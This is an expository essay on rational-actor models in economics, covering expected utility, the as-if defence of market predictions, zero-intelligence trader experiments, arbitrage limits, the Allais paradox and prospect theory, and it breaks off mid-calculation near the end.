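# Rational-Actor Models, Real Behaviour, and Whether More Intelligence Means Better Outcomes

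## What a rational-actor model claims

In a rational-actor model, an agent (a person, household, firm or sometimes a machine) has consistent preferences and beliefs, and picks the option that best satisfies its preferences given its beliefs. Economists use such models to predict how shoppers will respond to a tax or how workers will save for retirement. Philosophers and decision theorists use the same mathematics to work out how people ought to choose.

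When people end up with less than they might have had, rational-actor models raise the question of how much of the shortfall comes from limited thinking and how much from people's aims, incentives and resources. Better thinking could correct the part caused by limited thinking but would do little about the rest. The answer matters for the argument that more cognitive capability, in people or in AI, leads directly to better outcomes. Cognitive capability means the capacity to find options, predict consequences and identify the best choice for a given aim.

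### Preferences, beliefs and constraints

Preferences are an agent's ranking of consequences, including its attitudes to risk, delay and other people. Beliefs are what the agent thinks is true or likely. Constraints, such as income, prices, the law and the number of hours in a day, determine which options are available. A commuter who wants to arrive early, believes the train is running late and cannot afford a taxi takes the bus. If any one of the three changes, the choice may change too.

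In ordinary speech, a rational person is a sensible one. Collins's *Rationality* gives the economist's narrower meaning, in which a person is rational if their preferences satisfy certain principles, whether or not their decisions are reasonable or self-interested. Completeness means the person can compare any two options, so someone offered a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.

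Philosophers dispute both transitivity and completeness, though they look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up earns him $10,000 and adds a shock too small to notice, so he prefers every setting to the one below it. Yet setting 1,000 is agony, and he prefers setting 0 to that. His preferences are circular, and it is hard to say which of them is unreasonable. Completeness may fail when a person has no settled view about which of two very different careers is better.

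Most choices also involve uncertainty. The standard treatment is expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values o. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

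Suppose instead that the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4. Choices under risk therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, including completeness and transitivity, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Leonard Savage later derived probabilities from preferences too. In his theory, a person who would rather bet on rain than on snow counts as thinking rain more likely. Neither theorem requires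 the agent to calculate anything or to have anything like a utility function in its head, and some philosophers have argued on these grounds against reading the theorems as psychology.

Two further assumptions deal with evidence and with time. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief in a hypothesis H on seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the walker owns a barometer that reads high before 30 percent of rainy days and 90 percent of dry ones. If it reads high this morning, the chance of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or one third. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella at home is now the better choice, with an expected utility of 6.7 against 5 for taking it.

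Exponential discounting shrinks the value of a future benefit by the same proportion for each period of waiting, so a benefit t periods away has weight δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 a year, 100 units of utility count for 90 when they are one year away and 81 when two years away. An agent who discounts this way and plans today to wait from year ten to year eleven for a larger reward will still want to wait when year ten arrives.

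DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, a survey of evidence from outside the laboratory, writes the whole apparatus as one problem. Person i picks, from the options X_i, the plan that maximises

Σ_t δ^t Σ_s p(s_t) × U(x_i^t | s_t)

The inner sum is expected utility across the possible states of the world, s, at a given date. The outer sum adds these expected utilities across dates, discounting later ones. He notes that, strictly speaking, the model requires only time consistency, meaning that plans do not reverse merely because the date is near. A constant δ is the usual way to ensure this.

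### Consistency, self-interest and calculation

DellaVigna's formula includes assumptions that the axioms don't. The payoffs are person i's own, and the agent solves the problem no matter how hard it is. Economists and their critics often don't distinguish these assumptions from consistency, and call them all homo economicus.

Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, defines the rational actor as someone who has well-defined preferences and unbiased beliefs, chooses optimally, and acts mainly out of self-interest, but may be altruistic toward friends and family. He adds that choosing optimally implies infinite cognitive ability and infinite willpower.

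Some of these claims can be true of a person while others are false. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to strangers in good years and bad may be consistent, but she is not self-interested in the narrow sense. Expected utility theory allows for her because it doesn't specify what an agent cares about. A chess player who wants only to win has simple, selfish preferences but still cannot find the best move. Thaler contrasts chess with tic-tac-toe, which a bright first grader can learn to play optimally. He complains that economists assume people are as good at working out how much to save for retirement as at deciding how many eggs to buy.

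Staying consistent sometimes requires calculation. A simple agent in a simple world can do it without any, but a shopper comparing 17 percent off a kettle with a $9 rebate on the same kettle elsewhere has to do arithmetic to keep her preferences consistent, and the computation grows as the options become more complicated.

The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each claim and the remedies differ. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) sorted the research for which Thaler won the economics prize into three categories: cognitive limitations, self-control problems and social preferences. Cognitive limitations contradict the assumption of unlimited calculation, and more capability would by definition reduce them. Social preferences contradict the assumption of self-interest, and there is no reason to expect a cleverer person to stop caring about fairness. Self-control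 problems are harder to place, because someone who plans to exercise tomorrow and then stays on the sofa has broken time consistency, but may have either forecast his own behaviour badly or known exactly what would happen.

Amartya Sen made a different complaint in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" (excerpted in the 2006 blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*). He objected that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Someone who has no use for the differences among these, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool." If the ranking that drives a person's choices differs from the ranking of what is good for him, following it more efficiently may not make him better off, even if his choices are perfectly consistent.

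### From Mill to the choice machine

Economists developed homo economicus largely by removing motives from it. In an 1836 essay, John Stuart Mill proposed that political economy should study people only insofar as they pursue wealth and can judge how to get it. He kept two motives that work against the pursuit of wealth, dislike of work and the desire for costly pleasures now. He remarked that no economist was absurd enough to think people were really like this. It was an abstraction for the purposes of a science, like a line without breadth in geometry. Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, finds a much richer psychology in Mill than his early critics did, with desires for leisure, luxury and sexual relations as well as money.

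The name "economic man" came from critics. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker used it in 1874 while mildly criticizing Mill, and in 1878 the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet used the Latin form, *homo economicus*, to dismiss a kind of person he said had never existed.

By then William Stanley Jevons had begun to recast Mill's wealth-seeker as someone who weighs pleasures against pains, and in 1881 Francis Edgeworth declared that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Maffeo Pantaleoni adopted the Latin name, homo economicus, with approval in 1889. By 1900 Vilfredo Pareto no longer needed pleasure or any other motive in the model, only the choices a person makes. If an ascetic prefers ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner, the economist can record that preference and work from it.

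Later work made the model more exact. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that the theory of demand needs only a ranking of bundles of goods, so satisfaction need not be measured. In 1938 Paul Samuelson started from observed choices instead of a ranking. He assumed that if a buyer picks one bundle when she could afford another, she will pick the other only when she cannot afford the first. A buyer whose choices fit this pattern behaves as if she were maximising something, and the economist need not know what. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage extended the approach to risk.

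Hudík, in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, concludes from this history that selfishness was never at the core of the model and that its critics have been attacking a straw man. He is right about the axioms, but the case is weaker for how economists use the model in practice. He concedes Edgeworth's remark, and he grants that anyone who applies the model must first assume what people want, an assumption that probably provides almost all of the explanation. In applied work, economists have often assumed that people want their own gain. Schlicht (2020), in *The Homo Economicus Under Experimental Attack*, says they do so "almost habitually", as a theoretical tool that they know to be unrealistic.

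### Where a decision can go wrong

The modern theory leaves a gap. It is a test of whether choices hang together, and a person can be consistently wrong. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, set out a framework that allows for this. An agent chooses an action x from the set X of those available. It cares about certain consequences, y. Given the information I, each action leads to a probability distribution over those consequences, which they write F(y | x, I). The best choice solves

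max u(F(· | x, I)), over all x in X

The function u stands for what the agent wants on reflection. It applies to the entire distribution of results, so it includes expected utility as a special case but also allows for agents who care in some other way about how widely the results are spread. A choice is improvable if a perfect optimiser with the same information and aims would choose differently.

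A decision can fall short of this standard in three ways. The first is that the agent misunderstands the problem, which Bernheim and colleagues call characterization failure. The agent may think the options are Z when they are really X, like a patient who has never heard of a second treatment, or think that actions lead to consequences according to G when the truth is F, like a borrower who mistakes a teaser rate for the permanent rate. The second is judgment failure, in which the agent pursues the wrong objective, v instead of u. The third is optimization failure, in which the agent understands the problem and has the right objective but does not find or choose the best option, like a traveller with a complete timetable who overlooks the fastest of forty connections.

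Of these failures, cognitive capability most directly repairs optimization failure, because searching and comparing are what capability is for. It also repairs much of characterization failure, because a better reasoner will notice the clause about the teaser rate and work out what it costs over ten years. But if the clause is missing from the papers she has, no amount of reasoning is certain to recover it.

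Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove an instance of judgment failure. Suppose someone claims that people drink too much soda because they give health too little weight. An investigator might show that the drinkers never thought about their health, had false beliefs about sugar, or did not grasp what illness would do to their lives, but these are all misunderstandings of consequences rather than failures of judgment. If a drinker understands all of this and still thinks the pleasure is worth the harm, the investigator has no further facts to offer. It is also unclear what more capability would correct in that case.

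A choice can be sensible, given the time and effort that thinking takes, even if it could be improved. Someone who buys the usual brand of rice without reading the other labels may lose a few cents but save time that is worth more to her. A helper who could read every label instantly would pick the cheaper brand for her. So a machine that reduces the time and effort of thinking could improve people's choices even when they were not making mistakes.

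The framework treats the agent's information, I, as fixed. Bernheim and colleagues note this and add that a similar framework could cover choices about what to find out. This matters a great deal for judging capability, because a capable agent may also go and learn more. Without a barometer, a walker who optimises flawlessly takes the umbrella every time and gets an expected utility of 5. With one, she leaves the umbrella at home on the 54 percent of days when the reading is high and takes it on the rest, which raises her expected utility to 5.9. Better reasoning might have led her to conclude that a barometer was worth having, but she could not have gained the extra 0.9 without getting one.

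### Three people refuse a bet

Suppose a stranger offers three people the same bet on a fair coin. Each would win $110 on heads and lose $100 on tails. All three refuse, although the expected gain is 0.5 × $110 − 0.5 × $100 = $5.

Ana cares only about the average gain, but she miscalculates it as minus $5. Ben also cares only about the average, but he has misread the offer and thinks that heads pays $10, which would make the bet worth minus $45. Chloe has read the terms correctly and knows that the bet is worth $5 on average, but she does not want a 50% chance of losing $100. An observer who saw only their answers would record three identical refusals. Yet Ana's is an optimization failure, Ben's is a characterization failure, and Chloe's may be no failure at all. A calculator would change Ana's answer and a second reading would change Ben's, but Chloe has already understood the terms and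 worked out the average, which is all that more capability would allow her to do.

That verdict on Chloe depends on treating her dislike of the risk as a real preference. The traditional explanation goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that extra money is worth less to a person the more he already has, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. But if Chloe's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook form of Bernoulli's idea, she should refuse the bet only if everything she owns is worth less than $1,100. Above that figure, her utility curve is so close to straight over the $210 between losing and winning that she should accept.

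Many people who turn down bets of this size own far more. Either they dislike risk in a way that a curve over total wealth does not capture, or they are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the idea that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. Bernheim and colleagues treat aversion to small risks as an open question, and it is one of the two patterns they tested in experiments.

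The bet also shows how a good decision differs from a good outcome. If Ana finds her error and accepts, half the time she will lose $100 and would have been richer had she not corrected her arithmetic. Her decision is still the right one given her aims and information. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a person can also reach the best option for the wrong reason. If Ben had shared Chloe's dislike of risk, his misreading would still have led him to the best choice for him.

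One traditional argument for maximising expected utility is that luck averages out over many repetitions, but it does so slowly. Ana has about a 69 percent chance of being ahead after 100 independent rounds of this favourable bet, and about a 93 percent chance after 1,000. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and those choices are not independent repetitions of the same bet, so a better decision-maker can easily do worse than a poor one.

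How good an outcome is also depends on who judges it and by what measure. An accountant who looks only at money would find that Chloe gives up an average of $5 each time she refuses. By her own ranking she gives up nothing, so an adviser serving her aims would tell her to keep refusing, even if it were far more intelligent than she is.

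## The case that the model predicts markets even if it misdescribes people

Many economists concede that rational-actor models describe individuals badly, but argue that the models still predict markets because competition and limited budgets produce much of the behaviour that the models attribute to reasoning. For example, an official who raises the tax on cigarettes needs to know how far total sales will fall. Some smokers will cut down, others will carry on, and a few may even smoke more, but their individual reasons hardly matter to the forecast.

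The defence also bears on the value of intelligence, because better reasoners have less to add to a market that already works well when the people in it reason poorly.

### Friedman's billiard player

The Chicago economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of the defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. For example, the formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum, but it works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The assumption is false in both cases, so a physicist has to learn where the formula applies by trying it.

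Friedman's most famous example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict his shots well by supposing that he measures the angles by eye and solves the relevant equations before each stroke. The player does none of this, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow reach much the same result. Friedman thought economists may likewise treat firms as if they calculated the most profitable price and output, because firms that strayed far from them would be unlikely to last.

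Friedman's example fits firms better than households. He chose an expert player, someone who had practised for years and outlasted weaker competitors. Most people choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives, they learn slowly whether they chose well, and no competition removes those who chose badly. A household that saves too little for retirement ends up poorer, but its choices still count in the statistics.

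### Survival without foresight

Three years earlier, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian had worked out how competition might do the selecting. He began by denying that a firm facing an uncertain future can maximise profit, because each action has a range of possible results. A manager can prefer an action with a higher average profit or one with a narrower spread, but it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum.

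Alchian then supposed that nobody has any foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the travellers will be a day later. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though each traveller keeps to the same path. Likewise, when wages rise, the firms that happen to use less labour will survive and grow, and the industry will look as if it had responded sensibly.

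The argument establishes less than its later users sometimes need. Survival requires positive profits, which only means doing better than existing competitors. Alchian compared it to a race that someone wins even if all the runners loaf. Luck can also look like skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops once both players have won equally often. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck.

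Selection therefore supports predictions about which way an industry will move, provided the new conditions last long enough for badly placed firms to fail. It gives little reason to think the surviving firms are close to the best possible. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) still rely on Alchian to defend modelling firms as rational maximisers, and they have a good case when the question is which way an industry will move.

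### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 Gary Becker offered a different argument for consumers, who don't go bankrupt when they choose badly. He asked what would happen to demand if people did not maximise anything, but either tried to repeat their past purchases out of habit or chose at random from everything they could afford.

Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, works through the random version. A shopper has income I to divide between two goods, and she chooses by throwing a dart at her budget line. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, the share of income she spends on the first good averages one half. At a price of p she therefore buys, on average,

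I / (2p)

Shoppers with $100 buy an average of 50 units when the price is $1 and 25 when it is $2. They buy less even though they have no preferences, because the higher price cuts the most they can afford from 100 units to 50.

Individual shoppers often break the rule that people buy more of a good when its price falls. If the price drops from $2 to $1 and each shopper splits their income at random again, one in four should buy less of the cheaper good. In Peck's spreadsheet simulation, four of the first 14 did so, yet the average purchase across his whole sample rose from 22.7 units to 42.6. Even if some splits are more likely than others, average demand exactly matches that of a single consistent maximiser as long as the average share of income spent on each good doesn't change with prices.

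A crowd of shoppers who choose at random and a crowd of careful shoppers who each want to split their spending evenly would generate the same total demand at every price. The rational model can therefore forecast sales correctly even if shoppers are not rational, so its success is poor evidence that they are. Becker thought this result protected the usual assumption of rationality, because markets would behave as economists expected even if the assumption were false. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi replies that it is strange to keep an assumption that makes no difference. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer take the argument further in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013), using Friedman's own test of predictive success. If random and rational shoppers predict market demand equally well, that test gives no reason to prefer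 the rational ones, and economists lose their grounds for inferring that the market gives people what they want.

Poor choices can leave shoppers much worse off without affecting the demand figures. Suppose two goods each cost $1 and a shopper's satisfaction is the square root of the product of the two quantities, a standard textbook form. A maximiser with $100 buys 50 of each and scores 50. A shopper with the same tastes who divides her $100 at random scores about 39 on average, which a maximiser could reach with only $79. Choosing better would be worth about a fifth of her income to her, but the market demand curve would not move.

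Becker's argument also doesn't explain where prices come from. Marcus Shera recounts that Israel Kirzner replied to Becker the same year that not everyone in a market equilibrium can take prices as given, so at least some people must be acting with a purpose. The shoppers in the example respond to a change from $1 to $2, but nothing they do explains why the price changed.

### Markets in the laboratory

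In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets each trader's cost or value and so knows in advance what price the theory predicts. Each seller learns privately what a unit will cost her if she sells it, and each buyer learns what the experimenter will pay him for a unit if he buys one. Each trader keeps the difference between that figure and the price.

Edward Chamberlin ran such a market in 1948. His buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in private. Prices fluctuated, and the traders captured only part of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith put the same kind of traders in a continuous double auction, where anyone may call out a bid or an offer at any time and everybody hears it. Prices soon approached the level at which supply equals demand, even though none of the traders knew what that price was. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, count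 this among the most important results in experimental economics, and thousands of later experiments have reproduced it.

That is a success for the as-if defence. The theory assumes that traders know the going price and optimise against it. Smith's traders knew only their own costs or values and what others had called out, yet the theory still predicted the outcome. But the contrast with Chamberlin suggests that much of this success was due to the rules of trading.

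In the early 1990s Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found a way to measure how much by replacing the human traders with programs that had no strategy. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the work began in a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon, where students had to write trading strategies and wanted their teachers to enter one too. The teachers' program was one line long. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not learn, and its only restriction was that it could not propose a trade at a loss.

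Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of market, each with 12 traders, under five patterns of supply and demand. The traders were business students in the first, the random programs with the no-loss rule in the second, and random programs free to bid anything from 1 to 200 in the third. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. If a buyer values a car at $5,000 and the seller values it at $4,000, a sale creates a gain of $1,000. The price only determines how the two divide that gain, so efficiency depends on who trades with whom.

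| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | about 99 percent | settled quickly near the predicted level |
| Random bids, no losses allowed | about 99 percent | scattered around the predicted level |
| Random bids, losses allowed | about 90 percent or less | did not settle |

The middle row surprised Gode and Sunder so much that they spent months looking for bugs. They found many, but none that changed the result. A small example shows how random bidding can do so well. Suppose one buyer values a unit at $150 and a second at $90, while one seller's cost is $50 and a second's is $120. The best result is a single sale from the $50 seller to the $150 buyer, for a gain of $100. If all four trade, the total gain is only $70, because including the second seller adds $120 in cost while including the second buyer adds only $90 in value.

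If buyers and sellers meet in pairs and name random prices under the no-loss rule, the $150 buyer and the $50 seller will strike a deal in about 22 percent of their meetings, because their price ranges overlap so much. The $90 buyer and the $50 seller will agree about 6 percent of the time, and the $150 buyer and the $120 seller about 4 percent. The $90 buyer and the $120 seller can never agree. The best trade is therefore the most likely to happen first, and once it has happened, the other two traders cannot reduce the total gain. An auction strengthens the effect, since only the highest bid and the lowest offer can be matched.

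In markets like these, near-perfect efficiency is no evidence that the traders are intelligent. If random bidding captures 99 percent of the possible gains, even the most intelligent traders could add at most the remaining one percent, however much they took from one another. Sunder thinks the result matters for financial markets in which AI agents trade.

Gjerstad and Shachat deny that the random traders' prices converge at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 in the random simulations and 1.70 among human subjects. It was 1.74 for a program that learned from past bids which offers were likely to be accepted, then chose the most profitable one. So stable prices seem to need some learning, though far less than full rationality.

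Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that Gode and Sunder misdescribed the no-loss rule by treating it as a budget limit that the market imposes. A real market cannot stop a buyer with $200 in his pocket from paying $120 for something worth $90 to him. Only the buyer can do that, by knowing what the thing is worth to him and refusing to pay more. Gjerstad and Shachat are right, so the experiment shows that the ability to recognise and refuse a bad deal is enough for high efficiency when the auction is well designed, and people who misread the terms of a loan lack that ability.

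The result also depends on the design of the auction. LiCalzi and colleagues, in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, replicated it and traced it to an overlooked trading rule, under which every sale cancels all standing bids and offers. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that efficiency falls when random traders can deal in several linked markets at once. It also reports that human traders' profits moved slightly closer to the theoretical pattern from one day to the next, while random traders' profits did not. Memory or strategy may therefore affect who gets the gains even where it barely affects their total.

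### Could any choice refute the model?

A defence based on prediction needs predictions that could turn out false. For an individual, these usually come from revealed preference, Paul Samuelson's method of checking whether a buyer's choices contradict one another.

Suppose a school cook has $100 to spend on apples at $2 a kilo and potatoes at $1. She buys 30 kilos of apples and 40 of potatoes. The next week apples are down to $1, her budget is $75, and she buys 20 kilos of apples and 55 of potatoes. The second basket would have cost $95 in the first week, and the first basket would have cost $70 in the second, so each week she could have afforded the basket she turned down. If she wants more food rather than less, no stable ranking of baskets can produce both choices.

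This test works only if the budgets cross. Peck points out that if only the price had changed, leaving the cook with $100 in both weeks, any pair of purchases would have been consistent with some ranking. Even when budgets cross, a single comparison is a weak test. If the cook had chosen at random in the second week, she would have contradicted her first choice only one time in three. Experimenters therefore give each subject many budgets and test whether the choices are more consistent than random ones would be. Becker's random shopper is a natural benchmark. Moscati and Tubaro note in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* that researchers have used his model both to assess rational choice theory and to support as-if arguments for it.

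The same data can be used to measure how inconsistent someone is. One common score, which goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat, is based on how far all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. If the cook had had a little over 5 percent less to spend each week, she could not have afforded her second basket in the first week, so she scores 0.95 out of 1. Economists have since compared such scores with household wealth. A person with foolish aims or false beliefs can still score high, for example by consistently buying a useless medicine.

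Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, doubts that any such test can refute the theory. He thinks experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their payoffs, usually money, but he distinguishes this from the claim that they maximise utility, which nobody can observe. If a subject chooses a certain $10 over a 2 percent chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, an economist can assume that she dislikes risk. If people vote in large elections, where one vote almost never changes the result, an economist can assume that they enjoy voting. Hodgson (2003), an earlier paper of the same title, used the voting case to argue that all the predictions come from these added assumptions.

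Herbert Gintis, an economist who accepts that people often don't maximise money, replies that rationality means consistency, which rules out some behaviour. Hodgson answers that a determined defender can always explain inconsistency away, because no two occasions are identical. If the cook's second week was colder than her first, for example, potatoes may have appealed more, and the defender can treat the second week's potatoes as a different good.

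Hodgson is right that no observation can logically refute the bare statement that people maximise something. But if a subject makes 50 choices on a screen in half an hour and a defender of that statement explains each contradiction by a change of taste, the defender can no longer predict the next choice. A consistency test can refute the claim that one stable ranking of these goods explains these choices, and economists need that claim to forecast anything. Much the same holds for other sciences, as Hodgson acknowledges, because scientists nearly always test a general principle together with more specific assumptions.

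His complaint is stronger when the economist adds the extra motive after seeing the result. "People enjoy voting" explains turnout only if it also predicts something else, such as who will vote when it rains.

### When a few mistakes move the market

The defence is strongest for predictions about how total purchases respond to prices and costs, and about ordinary goods in competitive markets where each person knows what the good is worth to them. It is much weaker for asset markets, where a share's worth to a buyer depends partly on what someone else will pay for it later. Ladley describes experiments in which subjects trade an asset that pays a dividend each period and has a known buy-back price at the end. The asset's remaining value falls steadily, but its price typically rises well above that value and then crashes.

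Economists who trust financial markets usually point to arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. If careless investors push a share's price too high, a rational trader can borrow the share, sell it and buy it back when the price falls. A few rational traders with enough money could then correct everyone else's errors.

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why arbitrage may fail to correct prices. Professional traders mostly use other people's money. If they bet against an overpriced share and it becomes more overpriced, they lose money in the short run, and their clients may withdraw their funds just when the opportunity is best. The traders can then go out of business before the price falls.

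In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give its own shareholders about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Palm closed its first day at about $95. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least $140, even if the rest of 3Com was worth nothing, but it closed at about $82. The calculation was easy and newspapers printed it, so more intelligence would not have closed the gap. It lasted for weeks because traders lacked Palm shares to borrow and sell short.

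Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran gave a more general account in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), arguing that the effect of a few irrational people depends on how others can best respond to them. Actions are strategic substitutes when people gain by doing less of something as others do more of it. If too many people open cafés on one street, a careful newcomer goes elsewhere, which offsets their mistake. Actions are strategic complements when people gain by moving in the same direction as others. A shop whose rivals keep their prices high can profitably keep its own high too, which adds to their mistake.

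Fehr and Tyran tested this in a laboratory pricing game. Subjects played firms, and partway through the experimenters announced a monetary shock that changed the equilibrium price. Prices reached the new level very quickly when they were substitutes, but adjusted slowly when they were complements, and the players lost a good deal of money during the slow adjustment.

Inattentive firms can keep the average price much further from the rational prediction when prices are complements than when they are substitutes. Suppose a shock lowers the equilibrium price from $20 to $10, but one firm in five doesn't notice and keeps charging $20. If the other firms ignored this and charged $10, the average price would be $12. Now suppose prices are strong substitutes, so that each alert firm charges 90 cents less than $10 for every dollar the average is above $10. The average is then $11.16, close to the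 $10 that a model with only rational firms predicts. If prices are equally strong complements, each alert firm charges 90 cents more than $10 for every such dollar, and the average is $17.14.

In the case of complements, the alert firms charge $16.43. They know about the shock, have worked out what the inattentive firms will do, and are choosing the best price available to them. Making them more intelligent would not change the average price. It would fall to $10 only if the one firm in five that missed the shock learned about it.

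## The case that people depart from the model in systematic ways

Becker's random shoppers produce an orderly market because their whims cancel out, but if most people err in the same direction, the errors stay in the average. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have gathered evidence that people depart from the rational-actor model in predictable ways, and this work has become the field of behavioural economics. Some of these departures break the rules of consistent choice. Others involve false beliefs, and a few contradict only the assumption of self-interest.

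### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many careful people answer in a way that is inconsistent with expected utility theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller prizes in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. Each option is like drawing one ticket from a bag of 100. The prizes are in Israeli pounds, and a typical Israeli family at the time lived on about 3,000 a month.

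| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 33 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 34 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 35 to 100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Share choosing it | 18% | 82% | 83% | 17% |

The 72 subjects chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. A and B pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either. The same is true of C and D. On the first 34 tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. Most subjects chose B and C.

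The algebra leaves no way out. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Preferring B to A means that

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400)

which simplifies to 0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500). Preferring C to D means exactly the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, however much the person dislikes risk.

Financial professionals make the same choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payoffs that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. When one option was a certain $25,000, 68 percent took it. When the same $25,000 was removed from both options over the same range of market moves, 77 percent chose the riskier one. Just over half of the managers made both of these choices, which are inconsistent with each other.

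Leonard Savage, whose theory the paradox challenges, gave the inconsistent answers himself when Allais questioned him over lunch in 1952. After setting the problem out ticket by ticket, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

### The same money described twice

In another demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of subjects to imagine that they had received 1,000 pounds on top of whatever they owned. The subjects then chose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a certain gain of 500, and 84 percent took the certain 500. A different group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500, and 69 percent took the gamble.

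In both problems the safe option leaves the subject 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. An agent who cares only about their final wealth faces the same choice each time, so they should be equally cautious or reckless in both. Allais could at least argue that certainty is worth something in itself. It is harder to justify a choice that depends on whether the experimenter starts at 1,000 and adds or starts at 2,000 and subtracts.

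### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that they weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. In the 1992 version of the theory, a gamble that yields a gain x with probability p and otherwise a loss y has the value

V = w⁺(p) × v(x) + w⁻(1 − p) × v(y)

The value function is v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses. With exponents below 1, each further dollar matters less, so the step from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. This makes people cautious about gains. It also makes them willing to gamble to escape a loss, because losing $1,000 feels less than twice as bad as losing $500. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than gains of the same size.

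The weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the one for losses has the same form with δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

With these figures, a 5 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13 and a 95 percent chance gets about 0.79. Going from 99 percent to certainty adds about 17 times as much weight as going from 33 to 34 percent. That is why subjects in the Allais problem pay much more attention to ticket 34 when it makes the difference between a sure prize and a risky one than when both options are risky.

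The formula also gives a verdict on the bet that Chloe refused, an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The gain has a value of 62.6 and a weight of 0.421, while the loss has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454:

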